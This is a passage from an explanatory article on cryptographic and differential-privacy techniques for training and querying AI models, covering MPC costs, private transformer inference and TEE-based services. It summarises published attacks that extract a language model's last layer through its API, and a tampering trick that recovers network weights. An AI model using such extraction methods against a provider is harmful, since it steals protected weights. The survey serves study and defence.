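Fu and Wang list six published systems that use this kind of noise, and they attacked two of them. Neither system's code included the noise protocol described in its paper, so Fu and Wang rebuilt both protocols from the descriptions. Orchard, a system for private statistics, can sort people into groups by location. In a test of Orchard with 10,000 simulated users, they could almost always tell whether one randomly chosen user was in the data when the epsilon for each published number was 0.5 or less. DP-BREM+, a system for federated learning, trained a network with 26,010 weights at a total epsilon of about 1. When the noise scale was 2 or more, they identified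 the right dataset every time from a single round of training. An attacker who ignored the gaps was right as little as 61% of the time.

The fixed-point numbers common in MPC do not protect against attacks on imprecise noise when the servers scale up the noise in this way. Capano and colleagues had written that fixed-point numbers protect against such attacks.

The servers could round the true answer to the same coarse steps as the noise, which makes it less accurate, or carry extra digits throughout, which takes longer. Fu and Wang instead go back to using coin tosses. For noise with a scale of 3 and two decimal places, the servers draw a whole number from a distribution with scale 300 and read 240 as 2.40, so the noise can be any multiple of 0.01.

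To draw the whole number, they toss one biased coin for each of its binary digits. The coin for the digit worth 2^i comes up 1 with probability 1/(1 + e^(2^i/R)), where R is the scale. Dwork and colleagues had already derived this formula in 2006. If R is 4, the coins worth 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 come up 1 with probabilities of 44%, 38%, 27%, 12% and 2%. If only the coins worth 1 and 4 come up 1, the number is 5. Another coin sets the sign, and a small correction keeps zero from coming up twice as often as it should.

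Since the coins are independent, the servers can toss them all at once and need far fewer rounds of messages. With long delays between two semi-honest servers, the new method was up to 1,300 times faster than the flawed one for Laplace noise and up to 550 times faster for Gaussian noise. Hospitals setting up joint noise today therefore have no reason to accept the flaw for the sake of speed.

### Why clipping takes so long

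Drawing the noise is a small part of training a model with DP on encrypted records. Capano and colleagues timed the training of the digit-recognising network from the section on encrypted training, where each batch had 500 images:

| Training on one batch | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Encrypted, without DP | 6.5 |
| Encrypted, without DP, one image at a time | 628 |
| Encrypted, with DP | 1,237 |
| Federated, with DP | 0.25 |

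The last figure is for batches of 60 images on each participant's own computer, so it does not measure the same amount of work as the others. But at 1,237 seconds per batch, one pass through the 60,000 training images would take 41 hours, compared with 13 minutes without DP.

Almost all of the increase from 6.5 to 628 seconds comes from clipping. DP-SGD has to limit the size of each image's gradient separately, so the servers can no longer compute one gradient for many images together. In ordinary encrypted training, the servers send the values for a whole group of images in the same messages. When they process one image at a time, they have to wait for a reply at every step for every image, and this waiting causes most of the increase.

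The servers then clip the gradients, which took 719 of the 1,237 seconds. To find the length of one gradient, they square its 79,510 entries and add up the squares. They compare the length with the limit, without learning the result, and multiply every entry by the right factor. For a batch of 500 images, this takes about 40 million squarings and 40 million other multiplications.

Computing the factor requires dividing by a square root, one of the most awkward operations on shares. Suppose the gradient is (3, 4), whose squares add up to d = 25. To shorten it to length 1, the servers need 1/√25, or 0.2, but none of them may see the 25. As with division, they can start with a guess y and improve it, here by repeatedly replacing y with y(3 − dy²)/2. Starting from 0.1, this gives about 0.14, 0.17, 0.195 and 0.1998.

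When training data isn't encrypted, engineers avoid much of this work with ghost clipping, which finds the length of each gradient without computing the gradient. Capano and colleagues found no version of it for MPC, so the amount of work MPC now requires may partly reflect a lack of research. Only three of the 22 systems in their survey train on encrypted records with DP, and none of the three has publicly available code.

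### What the noise does to accuracy

Encrypted training takes longer but produces a better model. Capano and colleagues compared the accuracy of the digit-recognising network under several arrangements. Without DP, the network reached 96.6% with ordinary training and 92.3% with federated learning.

| Training method | Source of the noise | Accuracy at epsilon 1 | Accuracy at epsilon 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
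| Ordinary | Trusted curator | 95.8% | 96.4% |
| Encrypted | Joint sampling | 95.6% | 96.5% |
| Encrypted | Two servers, one may collude | 95.4% | 96.0% |
| Federated | Joint sampling | 87.1% | 90.0% |
| Federated | 100 participants, 50 may collude | 80.0% | 87.7% |
| Federated | 100 participants, 99 may collude | 15.2% | 72.7% |
| Federated | Each participant, local DP | 39.6% | 69.6% |

Encrypted training comes within 0.4 percentage points of training by a trusted curator, whether the two servers sample the noise jointly or each add their own. Joint sampling adds only about two seconds to a batch that takes 20 minutes, so there is little reason to avoid it.

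The choice is harder in federated learning. Partial noise adds about 2% to the running time, but using it to protect each participant against 99 others lowers accuracy by 72 percentage points at epsilon 1, leaving a network that does little better than guessing. Joint sampling avoids that loss but makes each round about 12 times as long, which would still be only about three seconds. The hospitals could also let a few servers generate the noise for all the participants, since the total variance depends on how many parties generate it.

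These numbers come from an easy task with very small images, and noise usually does more harm on harder tasks. The privacy guarantee also covers only one image at a time. A patient may have records at several hospitals, and with five records, an epsilon of 1 per record becomes 5 for the patient. Only about a quarter of the surveyed systems protect all of a user's data together, and none of these trains on encrypted records. To do both, the servers would have to find all of a person's records and limit their combined effect without seeing whose they are, and Capano and colleagues know of no established way to do this.

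Encrypted training also has to keep secret which records are in each batch, because much of the privacy guarantee depends on that secrecy, as it did for VaultGemma. In their tests, Capano and colleagues let one server choose the batches and tell the other, which is fast but means both servers know which records are in each batch. The stated epsilon therefore does not hold against either server if that server later examines the published model.

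### Doing less under encryption

Hospitals that cannot wait 41 hours for one pass through their data can move some of the work out of the encrypted computation, for example by doing it in advance on their own computers. *Private, Efficient, and Accurate* (Ruan, Xu and colleagues, 2023) describes a system called PEA, in which the data owners first turn each image into a short list of useful features and train a starting model. The servers then train only a logistic regression on those features. On CIFAR-10, the set of small photographs from the poisoning experiments, this was about 100 times faster than training a full image network under MPC and equally accurate. PEA also has a faster method for computing the inverse square root. But it shuffles the records instead of drawing each batch independently, and Capano and colleagues point out that the usual privacy accounting does not cover shuffling.

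Another option is to add noise only once. In *Distributed Learning without Distress* (2018), Jayaraman, Wang and colleagues let each owner train a complete model on its own records. The servers average the models under MPC and add noise to the average before revealing it. With 100 owners, one record can move the average only a hundredth as far as it can move a single model, so the noise can be a hundred times smaller. If the owners instead added noise to their own models before averaging, the errors would only partly cancel, and the average would be ten times as noisy. The method needs a known limit on how far one record can move a trained model. Such limits exist for simple models like logistic regression with a penalty on large weights, but not for neural networks.

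Jayaraman and colleagues therefore also describe a version for step-by-step training, in which the owners calculate gradients themselves and the servers only add them up with jointly generated noise. Everyone sees the noisy total after each step. With MPC alone, this would break the parties' agreement to reveal only the finished model. It is acceptable with DP because the privacy accounting already assumes that the attacker sees every update.

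Beimel and colleagues asked whether designing the function and the protocol together could bring this kind of saving. The following problem is similar to one of their examples. A million households stand in a row along a road, and an agency wants to find the stretch of 10,000 neighbouring households with the fewest infections. Under the two-step recipe, the servers would have to compare nearly a million overlapping stretches on shares. Instead, the households can form blocks of about 20 and publish a noisy total for each block. Anyone can then add up the block totals and find the lowest stretch on an ordinary computer. These totals reveal more than the agency asked for, but they are already noisy. The answer is only slightly less exact, because stretches have to begin at the edge of a block.

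### When each owner has different columns

Data owners cannot compute gradients locally if none of them has complete records. For example, a bank has its customers' account records, while a credit card company has the same people's purchases and a record of which payments were fraudulent. Neither can compute a joint model's error alone, so the kind of federated learning Gboard used does not work. *Secure and Privacy-Preserving Vertical Federated Learning* (Jin, Rachuri et al., 2026) proposes a compromise for this case.

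Each company runs its own network, without encryption, on the columns it holds to turn each customer's data into a short list of numbers. It splits these numbers into shares for three semi-honest servers, at most one of which may collude, and the card company does the same with its fraud labels. The servers train a joint model on the shares, add DP noise and release the model. Only this joint model, the last part of the network, runs under MPC.

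The companies can leave their own networks as they were or improve them along with the joint model. To improve its network, a company needs to know how the error for each customer depends on the numbers it sent, but that information could reveal the other company's data. The servers therefore release only a noisy gradient for the whole batch, and each company uses it to estimate the values for single customers. These estimates do not weaken the guarantee, because the company calculates them only from noisy output and its own data. Jin and colleagues report that this made it possible to train networks as complex as ResNet-18, a standard image network with 18 layers, which had been infeasible when all of the training ran under MPC.

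Before any of this, the companies have to match their records so that each row refers to the same person. Jin and colleagues leave the matching to a separate protocol called private set intersection, which finds the customers that two lists have in common without revealing the others. With the usual form of this protocol, the bank still learns which of its customers hold the other company's card, and noise added during training cannot hide this.

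## Private questions to a hosted model

To ask a hosted chatbot about a rash or a lawsuit, a person has to send the question to the company that runs it, and the company can read it. The company could send them the model instead, but it usually treats the weights as a trade secret. With two-party MPC, the user's device and the company's server can compute the answer together from the user's prompt and the company's weights. Only the user gets the answer, and the company doesn't learn the prompt.

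### Computing an answer layer by layer

A transformer turns each token of the prompt into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of similar blocks. Each block mostly multiplies numbers by weights and adds up the results, with a few more complicated functions in between, such as softmax. *BumbleBee* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) and *CryptoGen* (Zhang, Javidnia and colleagues, 2026) use homomorphic encryption for the multiplications and MPC on secret shares for the other functions. Homomorphic encryption lets the server add encrypted numbers, and multiply them by numbers it knows, without being able to decrypt them.

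In CryptoGen, one layer works like this:

1. The user's device encrypts its numbers and sends them to the server. Only the device has the key.
2. The server multiplies the encrypted numbers by its weights and adds them up.
3. The server subtracts a random mask from each encrypted result and sends it back.
4. The device decrypts what it receives. It now holds one share of each result, and the server holds the other, which is the mask.
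5. Device and server compute the next function, such as softmax, on their shares.
6. The device encrypts its share of the outcome and sends it to the server, which adds its own share. The server then has an encrypted number ready for the next layer.

Suppose the device's numbers are 7 and 3, the weights are 4 and 5, and all arithmetic is modulo 100. The server computes an encryption of 4·7 + 5·3 = 43 and subtracts a mask of 68. The device decrypts the result and gets −25, which is 75 modulo 100. The device's share, 75, and the server's share, 68, add up to 143, which is 43 modulo 100, but neither side knows that the result is 43.

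The first step turns each word into numbers using a table with one row per token (50,257 rows for GPT-2), and the server would learn the word if it saw which row the device wanted. The device can instead send an encrypted list with a 1 in that row's position and 0 everywhere else, which the server multiplies by the whole table. After the last block, the two sides compare the scores of all possible next tokens using shares of the scores, and the device learns which token scored highest. They then repeat the process for the following token.

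The company still learns how long the prompt and the answer are. The user learns the number, type and size of the layers.

### Which steps are expensive

Lu and colleagues ran LLaMA-7B, a language model with 7 billion weights, on a prompt of eight tokens. Their measurements for one new token give these shares:

| Operation | Share of time | Share of data traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplying by the model's weights | 66% | 19% |
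| Multiplying tokens by one another (attention) | 2% | 13% |
| SiLU, the model's activation function | 4% | 34% |
| Exponentials and divisions in softmax | 2% | 3% |
| Other multiplications in softmax and normalisation | 3% | 30% |
| Everything else | 22% | 1% |

Multiplying by billions of weights under encryption takes a lot of computation but few messages, while the activation function takes little computation but a lot of traffic. This explains an apparent disagreement in the literature. Das, Azad and Saxena (2026) write in *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* that functions such as softmax dominate the overhead. Matrix multiplication took most of the time in BumbleBee, however, because Lu and colleagues ran it on a fast local connection, where messages took little time. Lu and colleagues also suspect that earlier papers overstated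 the overhead of softmax because their programs divided every entry separately instead of computing one reciprocal per row and multiplying by it.

BumbleBee makes SiLU easier to compute by replacing it with four simpler pieces. The result is practically zero below −8 and practically equal to the input above 4, and two polynomials cover the range in between. The two sides compute all the pieces on shares and select the right one with secret comparisons, so neither learns which piece applied. The two polynomials nearly agree around −4, where they meet, so the comparisons can ignore the last few digits. Approximations of this kind hardly affect accuracy. On one language test, a smaller model answered 90.2% of questions correctly under BumbleBee and 90.3% without encryption.

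Attention relates every token to every other, so the work of computing softmax grows with the square of the number of tokens in the prompt. *CipherPrune* (2025) therefore drops less important tokens on the way through the model. Halving the number of tokens cuts the work for softmax to about a quarter and the work for the activation function to about half.

Ordinary chatbots store intermediate results for earlier tokens so that they don't have to recompute them for each new one. Older encrypted systems could not reuse these results, but CryptoGen can, because it keeps them on the server in encrypted form. In a test with GPT-2, CryptoGen took 9.6 seconds to run one block at a length of 64 tokens. At 512 tokens it took 65.6 seconds, about 86% of which was spent on attention, while an older system took 226 seconds. The version of GPT-2 tested has 12 blocks, so a single token would take CryptoGen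 about 13 minutes at that length.

### Minutes for every token

Das and colleagues reviewed 62 systems for private transformer inference. The table compares four that have run larger language models. The older figures come from their survey. All four systems assume semi-honest parties.

| System | Model | Setting | Time per token | Data per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BumbleBee (2025) | LLaMA-7B | User and company, ordinary processors, 1 gigabit per second | 8 minutes | 6.3 GB |
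| PUMA (2023) | LLaMA-7B | Three servers, 20 gigabits per second | 2.7 minutes | 2.1 GB |
| SIGMA (2024) | 13 billion weights | Two parties and a dealer, graphics processors | 38 seconds | 19 GB, plus 419 GB of keys |
| Cachemir (2026) | Llama-3-8B | Homomorphic encryption only, graphics processors | under 100 seconds | Encrypted input and output only |

PUMA is faster than BumbleBee partly because it spreads the work over three servers, which the user has to trust not to collude. SIGMA needs a dealer to prepare very large keys in advance. Like the dealer of multiplication triples, this dealer must not collude with either party. The 38 seconds do not include the time needed to prepare or deliver the keys.

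*Cachemir* (Yu, Soto and colleagues, 2026) doesn't use MPC. The device sends its encrypted prompt, and the server does everything else. But the server can only add and multiply the encrypted numbers, so it has to approximate every other function with polynomials. Each operation also adds noise to them, and the server has to run a slow refreshing procedure before the noise makes them unreadable.

These figures are hard to rank. Das and colleagues found that only one of the 1,891 possible pairs of systems had directly comparable published results. Prompt length alone makes a large difference. *Comet* (2025) reports that MPC took more than an hour to produce 16 tokens with Llama2-7B, given a 512-token prompt and a connection of 5 gigabits per second. Communication took up over 90% of that time.

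A 300-token chatbot reply would take about 40 hours with BumbleBee and transfer nearly 2 terabytes. With Cachemir, at 100 seconds per token, it would take more than eight hours. The models people want to ask are also much larger than these. According to Das and colleagues, the largest model run under full cryptographic protection has stayed at 13 billion weights since 2024, while commercial models have passed a trillion. For a model with 70 billion weights, they project between two minutes and about four hours per token, depending on the method. An ordinary server needs a few hundredths of a second. Their projection for BumbleBee, about 2.3 hours, is based on an early measurement of 832 seconds per token. Using the 8 minutes in the table instead gives about 80 minutes.

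Private inference is much closer to practical use for small models that classify text. *FuseFSS* (2026) processed a 128-token text with BERT-large, a model with about 340 million weights, in 3 seconds, using 2.4 GB of traffic and 37 GB of keys prepared in advance. A clinic could classify a patient's note this way if it had a fast connection and a dealer it trusted. *From Models to Services* (2026) points out that most tests stop at models of about this size. It also notes that users cannot adopt any of these methods on their own, because the company has to run the protocol too.

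### Why noise cannot hide the question

Adding noise costs far less than encryption, so it is tempting to protect the prompt with DP. The privacy unit would be the prompt, and the probability of any answer could differ by at most a factor of e^ε between any two prompts. Take the questions "Is 7 a prime number?" and "Is 8 a prime number?", to which the right answers are yes and no. Suppose the model answers each correctly with probability at least p. It then says yes to the first question with probability at least p, and yes to the second with probability at most 1 − p. DP requires

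p ≤ e^ε · (1 − p), and therefore p ≤ e^ε / (1 + e^ε).

At epsilon 0.1 the model cannot be right on both questions more than 52.5% of the time, barely better than a coin toss. At epsilon 1 the limit is 73%. A better model would not raise these limits, because they follow from the definition of DP alone. Nor would a smaller privacy unit, since the two questions differ in a single character.

This is the same formula as in the first section for an attacker who starts at even odds. Anyone who sees a correct answer can tell which of the two questions the user asked, so a reliable answer reveals the question. At epsilon 5 the model may be right 99.3% of the time, but an observer can be equally sure of the question. MPC avoids this conflict by showing the answer only to the user, who already knows the question.

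The limit also applies if the device adds noise to the prompt before sending it, because the server's answer is then a function of the noisy prompt. It does not necessarily apply if someone who knows the noise can correct for it afterwards. *SpliTEE* (2026) combines noise and a correction step with a trusted execution environment (TEE), the protected hardware that Gboard uses, and runs most of the model outside the TEE. Generating 800 tokens with a 4-billion-weight model took up to 36 seconds, compared with 83 seconds when the whole model ran inside the TEE. But one version uses an epsilon of 1 for each token, which adds up to 100 for a 100-token prompt and guarantees almost nothing about the prompt as a whole. Another version lowers epsilon as the prompt gets longer, but the total for 100 tokens is still 10.

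DP is still useful for protecting the training records. In that setting, neighbouring datasets differ in one training record, and the prompt stays the same. The model can output that 7 is prime whichever record is missing, because many other records contain the same fact. A company could train a model with DP, as Google did with VaultGemma, and then use MPC to answer questions about anything without adding more noise.

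### What users can learn from the answers

MPC gives the user essentially the same answer as an ordinary service. If the model has memorised someone's phone number, a prompt that extracts it from the ordinary service also extracts it under MPC, and the company can no longer see this happen.

Answers can reveal the model as well. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini et al., 2024) shows how to copy the last layer of a commercial model through its public interface. This layer turns a hidden list of numbers into a score for every token in the vocabulary. If the hidden list has 1,024 numbers, every list of scores is a weighted sum of the same 1,024 patterns, even though it has tens of thousands of entries. An attacker who collects somewhat more than 1,024 lists of scores can work out how many patterns there are and recover the layer's weights from them, up to a change of coordinates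 that doesn't affect the scores.

For under $20, the researchers copied the last layers of two small OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, and found that their hidden lists had 1,024 and 2,048 numbers. They estimated that copying the same layer of GPT-3.5 Turbo would cost less than $2,000. They did not get the rest of the weights. OpenAI's interface returned the probabilities of only a few tokens per query, but it also let users raise the scores of tokens they chose, which the researchers used to reconstruct the scores of all tokens. An MPC protocol that returned the same information would allow the same attack. BumbleBee's test runs return only the winning token, which reveals much less per query.

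In distillation, a developer trains a new model on a stronger model's answers, which copies the stronger model's behaviour without needing its weights or scores. In a joint advisory in September 2026, three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of doing this on an industrial scale. The agencies allege that the six companies have extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, partly through intermediaries that hid who was asking. China's Ministry of Commerce called the accusations groundless and said distillation is a common practice that US companies also use (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*).

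MPC would make such campaigns harder to detect. A company that sees neither prompts nor answers can still count and limit a customer's queries, but it can't notice that thousands of accounts are asking for the same kind of reasoning. For now, MPC's slowness protects the company better than any filter, though faster protocols would remove that protection. At 8 minutes per token, extracting a billion tokens would take one pair of machines about 15,000 years.

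A malicious user can learn more than the answers reveal. Suppose a simple network uses ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. In a protocol that assumes semi-honest users, the user's device can add a large number to its share just before this step, so that the hidden value becomes positive and passes through unchanged. It then subtracts the same number from its share of the result. Switching off activation functions this way reduces the network to sums and products, so the user can solve for its weights with ordinary algebra. The authentication codes described in the section on encrypted training prevent this tampering but add overhead. Only 4 of the 62 systems that Das and colleagues reviewed protect against malicious parties.

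### What companies use instead

Apple, Google and Meta all offer private AI services that rely on TEEs in servers. Before sending the encrypted prompt, the user's device checks which program the hardware is running, as phones do with Gboard. The model runs on unencrypted data inside the protected hardware, so answers arrive at close to normal speed.

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for requests that are too demanding for its phones and computers. In *Private Cloud Compute*, Apple promises that nobody but the user can access the data, not even Apple's own staff. It sets five requirements: the servers must keep nothing after answering, technical measures must enforce the promises, administrators must have no special access to a running server, attackers must not be able to single out one user's requests, and outside researchers must be able to check that the servers run the published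 software.

In 2026 Apple extended the service to Google's data centres, where it runs on chips from NVIDIA, Intel and Google. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* states that Apple devices will trust only Apple-approved software, even on Google's machines. For parts that could leak user data, the proof of which software is running must rest on at least two independent vendors. An attacker who stole one vendor's signing key, as in the attacks on the type of hardware Gboard uses, should therefore be unable to fake the whole proof. This resembles a collusion threshold of one out of two. Apple planned to phase in the full protections over a preview period that summer.

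Google followed in 2025 with *Private AI Compute*, whose uses on Pixel phones include suggestions from an assistant called Magic Cue and summaries of recordings. Google likewise promises that user data is available only to the user. The system's ordinary processors use AMD's TEEs, while the models run on Google's own AI chips, on a platform whose protection Google describes as "comparable to a typical TEE". Users therefore depend on Google for the hardware as well as the service. The security firm NCC Group (2025) spent 100 person-days reviewing the system for Google, but the review did not cover the AMD-based platform or the phone apps.

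In 2025 Meta announced Private Processing, which lets WhatsApp users choose to have an AI model summarise unread messages or suggest wording. WhatsApp encrypts messages so that only the people in a chat can read them, which ordinarily prevents Meta's servers from summarising them. Meta promises that neither it nor WhatsApp can read the messages processed this way. The requests pass through a relay run by another company, which hides the user's network address from Meta.

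Like Gboard's users, people who use these services have to trust the chip makers, whoever checks the published software and whoever guards the building. Two-party MPC keeps the prompt secret without that trust, because the prompt never exists in readable form outside the user's device. The user relies instead on the encryption and, with most current protocols, on the company to follow the protocol's steps.

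But MPC does not show the user which model the company ran. The company could enter the weights of a cheaper model, just as a clinic could enter a false patient count, and even a maliciously secure protocol would not prevent this. With a TEE, the user can check that the answer came from the promised model if the hardware's proof covers the weights as well as the program.
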